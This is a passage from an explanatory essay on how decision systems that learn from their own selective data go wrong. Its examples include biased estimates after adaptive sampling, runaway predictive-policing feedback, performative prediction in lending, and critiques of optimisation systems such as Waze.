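Denrell and March find that the bias is strongest against risky and novel options. A risky option is more likely to start with a bad run than a steady one with the same average, and a new one may do badly until people have learned how to use it. They also find that the bias shrinks when learning is slower or less precise. In the simulations by Pagan and colleagues, noise likewise let some wrongly excluded users back in. If the lenders waited for three failures before giving up, the average estimate would rise from 37.5% to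 about 44%, but fewer lenders would drop bad loans. For a type of loan that succeeds only 10% of the time, the share of lenders that drop it after their first few loans would fall from 81% to 73%.

This can happen even if a provider doesn't abandon an option completely. Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains when people merely choose an option less often after bad results. The bias also affects people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, most of whom end up underestimating the option.

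Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a general version for anyone who repeatedly chooses among several options. They assume that a better record never makes the collector less likely to choose an option, and that when the collector passes over an option, its record doesn't affect which of the others they choose. Under these assumptions, the average recorded result for every option is, in expectation, at or below its true value. The two are equal only if the number of times the collector tries an option doesn't depend on its results. Most standard methods for balancing exploration against reward meet both assumptions, including some that explore deliberately.

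Their smallest example has two options and three trials. The collector tries each option once, then tries the one that did better again, choosing the first if they tie. If the true success rates are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the bias in the first option's average is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2$$

When both options succeed half the time, the bias is about −6 percentage points for each, so three trials are enough to make both look worse than they are.

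This bias differs from the one in the lender's headline default rate of 5%, which was too low because it left out the riskier applicants. Nie and colleagues study the record of a single option, which is too pessimistic on average, and the only trials missing from it are those that a bad start prevented.

The size of the bias depends on how much one bad result affects later choices. In simulations with three options, Nie and colleagues found that the bias could be small for an option far behind the leader, because the collector would rarely have chosen it anyway. The bias can be larger for an option close to the leader, since a single unlucky result can decide whether the collector tries it again. In lending, this suggests that the applicants most at risk from the bias are those just good enough to compete for approval.

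Exploration reduces the bias but doesn't always remove it. A method that favoured options with few trials found the best option, and its estimate for that option soon became accurate. A method that always chose the current leader sometimes got stuck on an inferior option, so its estimate for the best option stayed too low. Under both methods, the inferior options could stay underestimated for a long time. Nie and colleagues can reduce the bias afterwards with a statistical correction if they know how the collector chose options. That supports the missing-data view, but a corrected estimate helps a dropped option only if it leads someone to try that option again.

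### Patrols that follow their own records

A bad record reduces the flow of new data in lending but can increase it in policing. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) use a simple model to show what happens when a police force sends officers wherever its records show the most crime.

Ensign and colleagues model a city with two areas and one police officer. An urn contains a red ball for each crime on record in the first area and a black ball for each crime on record in the second. Every morning the police draw a ball at random, send the officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the police add another ball of the same colour. In the basic version of the model, only crimes discovered this way add balls. Ensign and colleagues make the generous assumption that the officer discovers crime at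 its true rate, so the model contains no prejudice and no false records. They want patrols to be divided between the areas in the same proportion as crime.

Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate. If the urn starts with $n_r$ red and $n_b$ black balls, the first area's share of patrols eventually settles at a random value drawn from a $\text{Beta}(n_r, n_b)$ distribution, whose mean is the starting share, $n_r/(n_r+n_b)$. If the first area starts with 3 crimes on record and the second with 2, the final share could easily be 40% or 80%. If they start with 300 and 200, it will probably be between 58% and 62%. The correct share is 50% in both cases. A longer history makes the outcome more predictable but no more accurate, because the police keep confirming whatever imbalance they started with.

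Suppose a visit to the first area has a 10% chance of turning up a crime and a visit to the second has 11%. The police should send about 48% of patrols to the first area and 52% to the second. Instead, the second area's share approaches 100%, whatever the starting records. Each patrol there adds slightly more balls on average than a patrol in the first area, which leads to more patrols there.

This is the paper's best-known result, but it describes the very long run. While the second area's records grow by some factor, the first area's grow by roughly that factor raised to the power 10/11. If both areas start with the same large number of records, the second must reach about 2,000 times that number before it receives two-thirds of the patrols. Over any realistic period, the starting records matter much more than a difference of one percentage point.

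The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or when the police discard old records, since each new ball then has more influence. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most incidents on record, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. When each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, the urn was sending all patrols there within 1,000 simulated days.

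Their correction filters discovered crimes according to how heavily the police patrol each area. After discovering a crime, the police draw a second ball and add the record only if that ball is the other colour. Suppose the police discover a crime on 10% of visits to the first area and 11% of visits to the second, and 90% of patrols go to the first. Over 1,000 days, they discover 90 crimes in 900 visits to the first area and 11 crimes in 100 visits to the second. They keep a tenth of the first area's records, which is 9, and nine-tenths of the second area's, which is 9.9. The new records have the right ratio of 10 to 11, and as they accumulate they outweigh the old imbalance.

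In the Oakland simulation, the corrected urn settled close to the true rates. Ensign and colleagues also tested the filter on PredPol, a commercial system that predicts where crime will occur, without changing the software. Over a simulated year, PredPol's unfiltered predictions varied widely from run to run, while the filtered ones fluctuated around the correct split.

The filter is a form of inverse propensity weighting, as Ensign and colleagues point out, so a method from the missing-data view can stop this loop. The filter works because the random draw always gives both areas some chance of a patrol, which the weighting requires. It also relies on officers discovering crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail otherwise. They also find that adding incidents reported by residents weakens the runaway effect but does not eliminate it.

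### When people react to the prediction

In the urn model the crime rates stay the same whatever the police do. Often, though, a prediction changes the outcome, as when a bank charges a borrower more because it expects a default and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a mathematical account of such cases. They write $D(\theta)$ for the data that result when a provider uses a model with parameters $\theta$. Retraining means repeatedly choosing the model with the smallest error $\ell$ on the data that the previous model produced:

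$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\bigl[\ell(Z;\theta)\bigr]$$

Suppose 9% of a bank's customers would default if it charged them nothing extra for risk, and each percentage point of default that the bank predicts adds a quarter of a point to the actual rate. The bank first predicts 9%, but 11.25% of customers default. It retrains and predicts 11.25%, but 11.8% default. With further retraining, the predictions approach 12%, where they settle because $9 + 0.25 \times 12 = 12$. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data it produces. The 12% forecast matches the bank's records exactly, even though the bank's own pricing causes a quarter of the defaults.

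A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. With the usual squared error, the bank's average error when it predicts 12% is 0.1056. If it kept predicting 9%, then 11.25% would default and the average error would be 0.1003. The prediction would be slightly off, but fewer people would default and the outcomes would be easier to predict. Retraining doesn't find this better model, because each round assumes that the bank's next prediction won't change the data.

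Perdomo and colleagues also prove when retraining settles down. The condition involves three numbers:

- $\varepsilon$, the sensitivity, limits how much the data change when the model changes. It uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.
- $\beta$, the smoothness, limits how much a change in the data can change the slope of the error.
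- $\gamma$, the convexity, describes how sharply the error rises away from its minimum.

If $G(\theta)$ is the model that retraining produces after the provider has used $\theta$, then

$$\|G(\theta) - G(\phi)\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta - \phi\|$$

When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, so the process converges to a single stable model from any starting point. In the bank example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 and both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 2, so the ratio is 0.25 and the distance from 12% shrinks to a quarter of its size each round, from 3 points to 0.75 to 0.19. If each predicted point added 1.2 points to the default rate, the ratio would be above 1 and the predictions would rise until everyone defaulted.

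When people react only mildly, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that under similar conditions this model is close to the best one. The starting point doesn't matter, unlike in the urn with equal crime rates. But the theory assumes that using the same model twice always produces the same data, so it doesn't cover populations that past decisions permanently change. It also assumes that the bank sees what happens to everyone.

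### Retraining on accepted cases only

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that when a lender sees repayment only from the people it accepts, retraining can lead to a model as far as possible from the right one, even if nobody reacts to the predictions.

In their example, every applicant has a single recorded feature, $x$. For 90% of applicants $x$ is −1, for the other 10% it is +1, and everyone would repay. The lender predicts the probability of repayment as $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$ and accepts anyone for whom it is at least 50%. It can set $\theta$ anywhere from 0 to some maximum $B$. If $\theta$ is 0, it predicts 50% for everyone, and a higher $\theta$ raises the forecast for the +1 group while lowering it for the −1 group. With every outcome on record, the error is

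$$0.9\log(1+e^{\theta}) + 0.1\log(1+e^{-\theta})$$

which is smallest at $\theta = 0$. All applicants then just reach the 50% cut-off and get a loan.

Suppose the lender starts with any $\theta$ above 0. It accepts only the +1 group, and all of them repay. The first term disappears from the error because the −1 group has no outcomes, and the second term gets smaller as $\theta$ rises. Retraining therefore moves $\theta$ to $B$ in one step. If $B$ is 3 and there are 1,000 applicants, the lender predicts a 95% chance of repayment for 100 people and a 5% chance for the other 900. It turns down 900 people who would all have repaid, and its records show 100 loans with no defaults.

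The process converges very quickly here, but to the wrong model. The starting point matters again. A lender that begins at $\theta = 0$ accepts everyone, sees every outcome and stays at 0.

The example depends on an unusually rigid model. Because a single number sets both forecasts, raising the forecast for the +1 group lowers it for the −1 group. A lender that estimated the two groups separately would learn nothing about the −1 group, which is less damaging than learning something false. The proof therefore shows how bad things can get, but not how often they get that bad. But real credit models do apply patterns from accepted applicants to refused ones, and a lender can't tell from its repayment records whether those patterns hold.

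The remedy is the worst-case training described earlier, which uses the less favourable of two limits on each refused applicant's chance of repayment. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that it also limits the damage over repeated rounds. If one round of worst-case training ends up at most $\kappa$ away from where full data would have led, the long-run distance from the correct stable model is at most

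$$\frac{\kappa}{1 - \varepsilon\beta/\gamma}$$

This distance is a third more than $\kappa$ if people react as mildly as in the bank example, and ten times $\kappa$ if $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 0.9. The models may also keep moving within that distance, because the worst-case error doesn't always satisfy the smoothness condition.

The lender also needs useful limits. Valdrighi and colleagues obtain them by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repayment, which can differ by at most some constant $L_x$ for each unit of distance between their features. If $L_x$ is 0.15 and accepted applicants of one kind repay 80% of the time, refused applicants one unit away must repay between 65% and 95% of the time. Applying both versions of the method to the two-group example, with $B = 3$, gives these results:

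| How the lender trains | $\theta$ | Forecast for the 100 (+1) | Forecast for the 900 (−1) | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every outcome | 0 | 50% | 50% | 1,000 |
| On accepted applicants only | 3 | 95% | 5% | 100 |
| Worst case, with limits of 0 and 1 | 0.11 | 53% | 47% | 100 |
| Worst case, with $L_x = 0.15$ | 0 | 50% | 50% | 1,000 |

If the lender knows nothing about the refused applicants, worst-case training brings the model close to the right one, but the 900 people still fall just below the cut-off, so they get no loans and the lender still doesn't see whether they would repay. The lender approves them only when it knows enough to rule out very low repayment rates among them.

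In Valdrighi and colleagues' lending simulations, which ran for 400 rounds of retraining, a method that reuses data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as training on the latest accepted applicants alone. Their own method was fairly robust to a wrong value of $L_x$. Setting the constant 50% too high increased the distance from the correct stable model from 0.21 to 0.28 and left the prediction error unchanged. Setting it too low brought the model closer to the correct one in these simulations, but the limits may then exclude the truth, and the guarantee no longer holds.

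The main difficulty is finding the constant $L_x$. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that a lender with a fixed cut-off can't work it out from the people it accepts, and in most of their experiments they assume the lender knows it. In a further experiment, they estimated it from a small group of applicants whom the simulated lender had accepted at random.

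## The view that systems ignore what does not pay

Bounds, the patrol filter and worst-case training are tools for a provider that wants an accurate picture of the people it affects. Overdorf and colleagues doubt that many providers want one. In the August 2018 version of *POTs*, they argue that optimisation systems exist to produce benefit, not knowledge. Engineers collect only the data that help to raise the objective, so the database gives a distorted view of the people and places the system affects. A system can therefore work as its provider intended and earn a good profit while its records about everyone else are badly wrong.

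### Where the idea comes from

Seda Gürses, who co-wrote the paper, links the problem to a change in how companies sell software. In *Optimizing the Crisis* (2019), Phenomenal World's interview with her and Rebekah Overdorf, she says people used to buy a program such as Microsoft Word in a box. They installed it on their own computers, and their usage data stayed there. With an online service such as Google Docs, the company continuously measures what people do and uses the results to change the service. Its engineers could test two versions of a page and keep the one that brings in more money without learning why people preferred it.

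Overdorf and colleagues credit the original framing to Martha Poon, who has written on credit and studied the 2008 financial crisis. They take from her work the point that optimisation systems manage outcomes without having to explain them. For instance, a lender can charge a group of borrowers enough to cover the group's expected losses without knowing why any of them default. If the losses are as expected, the lender has little business reason to learn more.

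The other main source, Agre's *Surveillance and capture* (1994), contrasts two models of privacy. In the surveillance model, which comes from the history of secret police, someone watches people. In the capture model, organisations rearrange people's activities so that computers can track them as they happen. Agre (2001) traced capture to the traditional methods of systems analysis, in which analysts reorganise work until a computer can capture the information it needs.

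Agre's metaphors for capture come from language. A delivery firm might give its drivers a scanner with buttons for "collected", "delivered" and "nobody home". The firm then has a complete record of the work in that vocabulary. A driver who carries a parcel upstairs for a disabled customer has no button to record this, and if the firm sets hourly delivery targets, she may stop doing it. So capture can change what people do as well as leave things out of the record. Overdorf and colleagues add that a provider picks the vocabulary that serves its objective.

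### What the machine can observe

The 2020 version of *POTs* borrows a distinction that the software engineer Michael A. Jackson drew in 1995 between a machine and its application domain, the part of the world that engineers build the machine to affect. The two share certain events, such as a tap on a screen or a change in a phone's location, and the machine can respond only to these.

In Uber's case, the machine is the software that matches riders with drivers and sets fares. The application domain includes the riders and drivers, but also people who never use Uber, the streets, the market and local regulations. Overdorf and colleagues cite reports that Uber increases congestion and pollution and that its drivers misuse bike lanes. When a driver stops in a bike lane to let a passenger out, the software registers the end of the trip but not the cyclist who has to swerve into traffic.

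The August 2018 version expresses this limit as an observation function, $\omega$, which maps each state of the world to what the system records. If two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ produce the same record, so that $\omega(s_1) = \omega(s_2)$, the system has to treat them alike. Suppose two streets have the same length, speed limit and traffic, but one has a primary school on it. If the navigation app has no record of schools, it will treat the two streets alike, however much computing power it has.

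According to the first version of the paper, also from 2018, an analyst who wants to find out who loses has to measure benefit across everyone the system affects, not only those who supply its inputs. Data from other sources won't necessarily help, because the provider chooses these too. Uber, for example, may use Google's maps, web-tracking data and information from town councils, but it uses them to set fares and match riders.

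### How the harm grows with the provider's error

Overdorf and colleagues also give a mathematical model. Let $\theta$ be the system's settings, $U(\theta)$ the provider's own benefit and $B(\theta)$ the true benefit to society. The provider doesn't know $B$ and at best has its own version, $\hat{B}$, built from what it can observe.

A purely selfish provider maximises $U$. A well-meaning one also considers $\hat{B}$, and among the settings where it can't improve either quantity without reducing the other, it chooses the one with the highest $\hat{B}$. Call its choice $\theta^*$, and call the setting it would have chosen if it had known the true benefit $\theta_B$. The externality is the benefit that society loses through the provider's mistake:

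$$\Delta B = B(\theta_B) - B(\theta^*)$$

To see how this loss depends on the provider's error, Overdorf and colleagues replace a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the provider's version with the truth, so that it works with $(1-\varepsilon)\hat{B} + \varepsilon B$. They show that the true benefit then rises at a rate at least proportional to

$$\|\nabla B(\theta^*)\|^2$$

The gradient $\nabla B$ is the slope of the true benefit at the chosen setting. The slope is zero at the true optimum and gets steeper further away, so it measures how wrong the setting is.

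Suppose a navigation company decides how many cars an hour, $\theta$, to send down a side street. Counting both the drivers' time and the residents' peace and safety, the best number is 100, and society loses $0.01 \times (\theta - 100)^2$ dollars an hour at any other number. The company means well but doesn't know about the school.

| Cars an hour the company thinks best | Error | Loss to society per hour |
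|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | \$1 |
| 200 | 100 | \$100 |
| 300 | 200 | \$400 |

Doubling the error quadruples the loss. A company that ignored the residents altogether might send 600 cars, causing a loss of \$2,500 an hour. Overdorf and colleagues likewise expect the externality to be larger when the provider has no incentive to care than when it lacks knowledge.

The square rule assumes that benefits rise and fall smoothly around a single peak, and that the provider has come close to the best setting by its own version. It wouldn't hold for a street where traffic flows well up to 150 cars an hour and then jams. The model also adds a driver's saved minutes to a child's safety in a single total. Overdorf and colleagues accept the economist Amartya Sen's criticism that such totals leave out how welfare is distributed, and they admit they struggled to express their own proposal in these terms.

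### Waze and Pokémon Go

Leonia, New Jersey, is just off a bridge into New York City. As Waze became popular, it sent more and more drivers through the town at rush hour to avoid the highway. In Overdorf and colleagues' model of Leonia, driving through the town takes 4 minutes, so the app diverts drivers as soon as the highway takes longer than that. The residents get noisier and more dangerous streets, and the town may have to pay for more road repairs and policing. Leonia briefly closed its streets to non-local traffic, but a court ruled the closure illegal.

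Waze gets information about small streets from its users, who report accidents, traffic lights and speed traps, according to Phenomenal World. The app can also detect congestion in a town, because congestion slows its users down. It therefore responds to one of the harms it causes, but only once that harm affects drivers. Noise and danger to pedestrians don't lengthen the trip, so they don't affect the route.

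This is the best example for the theory, because the app's detailed information about streets ends roughly where its users' interests end. The evidence for the harm comes mostly from news reports, such as a 2018 *Los Angeles Times* story about crashes on one of the city's steepest streets. These reports show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Better information alone would not solve it. Overdorf and colleagues doubt that Waze could afford to account for every street's peculiarities, or that it could control what happens when several navigation apps divert drivers at once.

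Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around real places to catch virtual creatures, supports the theory less well. Overdorf and colleagues report that fewer creatures appear in rural areas and majority-black neighbourhoods because of an imbalance in the data behind the game's maps. Unlike in Leonia, the people who lost out included the game's own players. Niantic, the game's developer, tried to fix the problem and found it difficult. Niantic therefore looks more like a provider with poor data than one that gains by ignoring people.

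### Making ignored variables count

Outsiders can influence a system that responds only to what it records by translating a variable it ignores into one it uses. The August 2018 paper calls this "codifying" the variable. For example, Waze takes account of travel time but not children's safety. If a town lowers the speed limit near a school or installs speed bumps, driving past the school takes longer, and the app is more likely to choose another road. Some rural Pokémon Go players have added imaginary parks and footpaths to OpenStreetMap, a public map that the game uses, so that more creatures appear nearby. Gürses calls such tactics "unsolicited feedback".

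This works only if the system records something that outsiders can change and that affects its decisions. It also loses information. Waze records that the street is slow but not that it has a school, so its engineers couldn't use that record to protect schools if they later decided to.

Another concern is honesty. Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the use of misleading data to protect privacy, list dishonesty and polluted databases among its ethical problems. Overdorf and colleagues answer that optimisation systems aren't about knowledge. On that view, people who change the inputs are giving the system feedback about harms its provider has neglected. This answer is fairly convincing for a town that installs a real speed bump, since that deceives nobody. It is weak for OpenStreetMap, because people use a public map for knowledge, and a false footpath misleads walkers whatever the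 game's objective is.

### Every model leaves something out

Perhaps the theory blames business for something that no model can avoid. Carissimo and Korecki (2023), in *Limits of Optimization*, define optimisation as choosing an $x$ from a set $M$ such that

$$f(x) \ge f(m) \quad \text{for every } m \in M$$

Here $M$ is the set of possible states in the model and $f$ scores them. Societies are open systems, affected by countless outside factors, so a modeller has to draw a boundary to make the problem solvable. A variable outside that boundary may matter a great deal, but it can't affect which $x$ comes out best. This applies to a charity planning food deliveries as much as to Waze.

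Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, agree that a useful model often omits a great deal. A transport planner might describe a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level, and leaving out the rest may improve the plan.

So a system ignoring something is no evidence for Overdorf and colleagues' view. They need to show that what providers leave out depends on the objective. Waze fits, since it takes reports from drivers but gives non-users no way to report. Laufer and colleagues describe a medical case that also fits. An algorithm used on 200 million Americans a year was supposed to help direct health services to patients, but its designers trained it to predict future costs instead of needs. Because of a historical gap in access to care, it recommended extra resources for too few Black patients. It lacked information about how ill people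 were, which the objective made seem unnecessary.

The same reasoning suggests that a provider with a different objective would look at different information. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways to run a city's transport. A private company might maximise profit while meeting a contractual minimum of service to poor neighbourhoods, and a public agency might maximise access within a budget. The agency would need to know who has no way to get to work, while the company would need to know only whether it had met the minimum.

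### Ignorance, mistakes and intent

Even a pattern that matches the objective doesn't prove that anyone meant to ignore the rest. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that switches to a cheaper textile factory with dangerous working conditions. Its planners were careless if they didn't know about the conditions, but if they did, they left the workers out deliberately. The optimisation problem looks the same in both cases, so an investigator needs other evidence, such as what the planners had read or discussed.

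Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, name three causes of harm to outsiders: ignorance, error and a focus on short-term interests. To illustrate error, they describe a company that wrongly assumes its past hiring decisions were unbiased and hires with software trained on them. To illustrate short-term interests, they describe a firm that raises its quarterly sales with heavy discounts. Customers stockpile, then buy less while they wait for the next promotion.

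To illustrate ignorance, they imagine a company that gives employees separate time slots for the water cooler to reduce queues. Its managers overlook the value of the conversations that people have there. Nokhiz and colleagues correct the plan by adding a term to the objective:

$$\min \; \sum_j L_j(n_j) + \sum_{i,\ell} CB_{i\ell}$$

$L_j(n_j)$ is the loss from delay when $n_j$ people share slot $j$. $CB_{i\ell}$ is positive when the plan keeps employees $i$ and $\ell$ apart, because they miss a conversation, and negative when it brings them together. Suppose two colleagues who go at the same time lose 2 minutes to queueing, but their conversation saves 5 minutes of work. The original plan would separate them to avoid the queueing. With the extra term, going together is 3 minutes better than going separately, even if $CB_{i\ell}$ is zero when they go separately.

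The three examples are hypothetical, so they don't show which cause is most common. Nokhiz and colleagues also leave out problems that come from data collection and sampling. But the distinction matters because better information helps a company that is ignorant or mistaken, while one that knows about the harm and profits from it needs a different objective, or someone to impose a cost. Overdorf and colleagues complain that researchers too often treat harms as accidents of design, and so overlook the possibility that the provider got what it wanted.

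Economists often suggest taxing the harm. If a town could charge Waze for each car it sent past a school, the company would have a reason to record where the schools are. A fixed limit would give it less reason to learn. As Laufer and colleagues point out, the best solution under a constraint tends to lie at the limit. If a rule allowed 100 cars an hour, the app might send 100 even where sending 40 would add almost nothing to drivers' travel times.

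### The profit a provider loses by not looking

The most serious objection to the theory is that a lender loses profit when it overlooks good customers, so it has a reason to find them. The lender described earlier refused 100 applicants with short credit histories, 94 of whom would have repaid. If it earned \$200 on each repaid loan and lost \$2,000 on each default, lending to all 100 would have earned \$18,800 and lost \$12,000, for a profit of \$6,800. A competitor might lend to these applicants if the first lender doesn't.

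The objection does not apply to people who would never be customers. Waze earns nothing from making a street in Leonia quieter. Phenomenal World compares such residents to someone who lives under a flight path, has never bought a plane ticket and complains to the airline about the noise. The theory is therefore more convincing for non-users than for rejected applicants.

Even with applicants, only someone who already knows how they would behave can see the lost profit. If the lender assumes that these 100 people are like the average refused applicant, it expects 20 defaults and a loss of \$24,000, so it has no apparent reason to investigate. A competitor with the same kind of records would make the same calculation. The objection holds only if somebody has different information, such as rent payments, or is willing to pay for an experiment.

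Lenders can also profit from people they don't understand by charging them more. Gürses reports Poon's observation that lenders often lend to high-risk borrowers at disproportionately high interest rates rather than simply excluding them. Suppose the lender makes loans to all 400 refused applicants at a single price and expects 80 defaults. If everyone accepts and the higher price causes no extra defaults, it breaks even by earning \$500 on each repaid loan. If it lent only to the 100 people with short histories, it could break even at about \$128 per repaid loan.

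At \$500, the lender no longer loses anything by failing to recognise these good customers. Those who repay end up paying almost four times what their own risk requires, and the extra covers the losses on everyone else. The lender now sees their repayments, so it could discover its mistake, but it has little reason to correct it unless a competitor offers these customers a better price.

### When being included does harm

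People may have good reasons to stay out of the data, though missing data has so far been described as a loss for those left out. In the urn model of policing, recorded crime attracted patrols, so residents might reasonably prefer that fewer crimes be recorded. Gürses welcomes resistance in the United States to any introduction of facial recognition.

Measurement can also change what it is meant to measure. Carissimo and Korecki use the example of the SAT, an exam for American college applicants. Because colleges use the scores, students prepare for the exam itself, and some can afford tutors. The score then partly reflects family wealth. The water-cooler plan has a similar problem. To value each conversation, the company would have to find out who talks to whom and what comes of it, and employees who knew this might talk less freely.

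Overdorf and colleagues can answer part of this objection. They want the people affected to decide what to feed into the system, rather than have providers simply collect more, because they think these people know their own interests better than a provider can. But once someone has put a fact into the database, the provider can still use it for its own purposes.

The risk is clearest in lending. Scholars of debt and housing use the term "predatory inclusion" for giving disadvantaged people access to something on terms that end up harming them. Overdorf and colleagues warn that their own proposal for getting a bank to approve more poor applicants could lead to their dispossession in the long run, even if they get cheaper loans at first. They aren't sure any technical intervention could prevent that. Gürses asks whether anyone should want a tool that brings more people into such a system, even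 at lower interest rates, and says the question has no easy answer.

The lender's records might never show such harm, because they list a loan as repaid whether the borrower made the payments easily or sold her car to make them.

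## The view that outside information keeps the distortion small

Sceptics think few real systems are as isolated as the lender with 1,000 applicants, which learns about repayment only from its own borrowers, or the police in the urn model, who record only the crimes their officer discovers. Residents report crimes from areas that officers rarely visit, and a credit bureau can tell a lender how well people it refused are repaying other lenders. Sceptics also argue that human decision-makers learn from equally selective evidence, and that changing conditions eventually correct false beliefs. They accept that the distortion is real but think it is usually too small or brief to justify much alarm.

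### Adding residents' reports to the urn

Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that predictive policing systems usually receive both discovered and reported incidents, so they extend their urn model to include both. Each day, reports from both areas add balls to the urn regardless of where the officer goes, while discoveries add balls only for the area the officer visits. Reports have weight $w_r$ and discoveries have weight $w_d$, with $w_r + w_d = 1$.

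Reports make a large difference when the two areas have the same crime rate. If reports carry any weight, each area's long-run share of patrols is 50%, whatever the starting records. Suppose the urn begins with 300 balls for the first area and 200 for the second, and both kinds of incident count equally. When the records have grown eightfold, the first area's expected share has fallen from 60% to about 52.5%.

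With unequal crime rates, some error remains. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rates at which residents report crime in the two areas, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ the rates at which a visiting officer discovers it, with the second area having more crime. The first area's long-run share is

$$x^* = \frac{1+\kappa}{2} - \sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2 - \lambda^*\kappa}, \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{r_1}{r_1+r_2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{w_r(r_1+r_2)}{w_d(d_2-d_1)}$$

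Here $\lambda^*$ is the share the first area would get from reports alone. Ensign and colleagues assume that residents report crime at its true rate, in which case $\lambda^*$ is also the correct share. The ratio $\kappa$ compares the weight of all reports with the gap between the two discovery rates.

With equal weights and crime rates of 10% and 11%, $\lambda^*$ is 47.6%, $\kappa$ is 21, and the first area's share is $11 - \sqrt{111}$, or about 46.4%. Without reports, that share would eventually fall to zero. With rates of 10% and 30%, $\kappa$ is only 2 and the share is $1.5 - \sqrt{1.75}$, or about 17.7%, when it should be 25%.

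| Weight on reports | First area's share, crime rates 10% and 11% | First area's share, crime rates 10% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 17.7% |
| 90% | 47.5% | 24.0% |
| All (correct share) | 47.6% | 25.0% |

The error remains because the number of crimes police discover depends on both the crime rate and the number of patrols, which is itself set according to crime. Suppose two areas have crime rates of 10% and 30%, and the police start with the correct split, sending 25 of every 100 patrols to the first area. They will discover 2.5 crimes there and 22.5 in the second area, a ratio of 1 to 9 when the true ratio is 1 to 3. Reports arrive in the right ratio, but combining them with discoveries still overstates the second area's share of crime, so patrols shift towards it.

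This result is fairly reassuring for many cities. In the two Oakland areas that Ensign and colleagues simulated, the formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols, when the correct share is 56.7%. Their results for PredPol were less reassuring, because the software seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

The sceptics' case also depends on residents of different areas reporting crime at similar rates. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%, but residents of the second report crime half as often as those of the first. The first area then ends up with two-thirds of the patrols for any weight on reports above zero. Crimes that officers discover on patrol don't correct the error, because officers discover more crime where they patrol more, and the reports skew where they patrol. Ensign and colleagues accept that real crime reporting varies by area and by type of crime.

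### When applicants differ enough

Sometimes a system gets information about a neglected group without anyone planning it. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a series of firms that each hire one worker. Each firm picks the candidate with the highest predicted skill, and all later firms learn how that worker turned out. The two groups of workers are equally skilled, but the firms don't know this and estimate a separate formula for each group. A few unlucky early hires can make the firms underestimate one group.

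If every firm sees one candidate from each group, firms correct the mistake over time. Sometimes the favoured group's candidate is weak, so the firm hires the other one and every firm learns from the result. Komiyama and Noda prove that the total loss from hiring the wrong people then grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero.

This works much less well when the minority is small. With ten majority candidates for every minority candidate, all ten will be below average only about once in 1,024 rounds. A market that makes 1,000 hires may never have such a round, and the firms may never hire from the minority again. In a simple version with one recorded characteristic, Komiyama and Noda prove that minority hiring can stop in this way once the number of majority candidates in each round exceeds $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number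 of hires. The probability of this falls only slowly as $N$ grows.

These firms share all their hiring records, which is more than real competitors do. A lender that buys data from a credit bureau is in a similar position. If other lenders also refuse people with short credit histories, the bureau has no repayment records for those people.

### Human decision-makers have the same problem

An error in a model is a reason to avoid the model only if the alternative does better. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) imagine a hiring manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interview badly. The firm's data include job performance but not interviews, so a model that learns from his hires will underestimate other women with similar applications. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a person who studied the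 same data would probably make the same mistake.

There is field evidence that managers learn this way. In *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, Benson and Lepage (2025) studied a large American retailer with about a million workers and more than 27,000 managers between 2009 and 2016. They classed a manager's experience with a new worker as good or bad mainly by how long that worker stayed and why the worker left. Managers' first experiences alone reduced their later hiring of Black workers by 7.3%, or about 1,000 hires a year across the firm, even though good and bad experiences were about as common with Black workers as with white ones.

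Bad early experiences with Black workers had especially lasting effects, which looks like the hot stove effect. Managers who had one were less likely to have another with the Black workers they hired later, perhaps because they had raised their hiring standards. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) explains why such effects last in the same way as the feedback view, and results from an experimental labour market supported its main predictions.

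Benson and Lepage also found that managers responded to their own experiences but not to those of other managers in the same store. This is the best evidence for the sceptics on this point, because a model can use every manager's records, so one manager's unlucky first hire would be one case among a million. Benson and Lepage suggest that hiring algorithms that draw on many managers' experience could help.

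A model's decisions are also easier to examine than a manager's. An investigator can change one fact about an applicant, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. Nobody can do this with a manager, who may not know why he chose as he did. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that this advantage depends on the provider storing the model, its objective and its training data. Search engines and advertising networks retrain their models so often that they may not keep enough to reconstruct what happened, and even complete records would lack the outcomes that the provider never saw.

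### One model's error, repeated

The retailer's 27,000 managers didn't all have the same bad luck. A worker whom one manager underrated could apply to another, whose hires might reveal the mistake. A shared model removes some of this protection.

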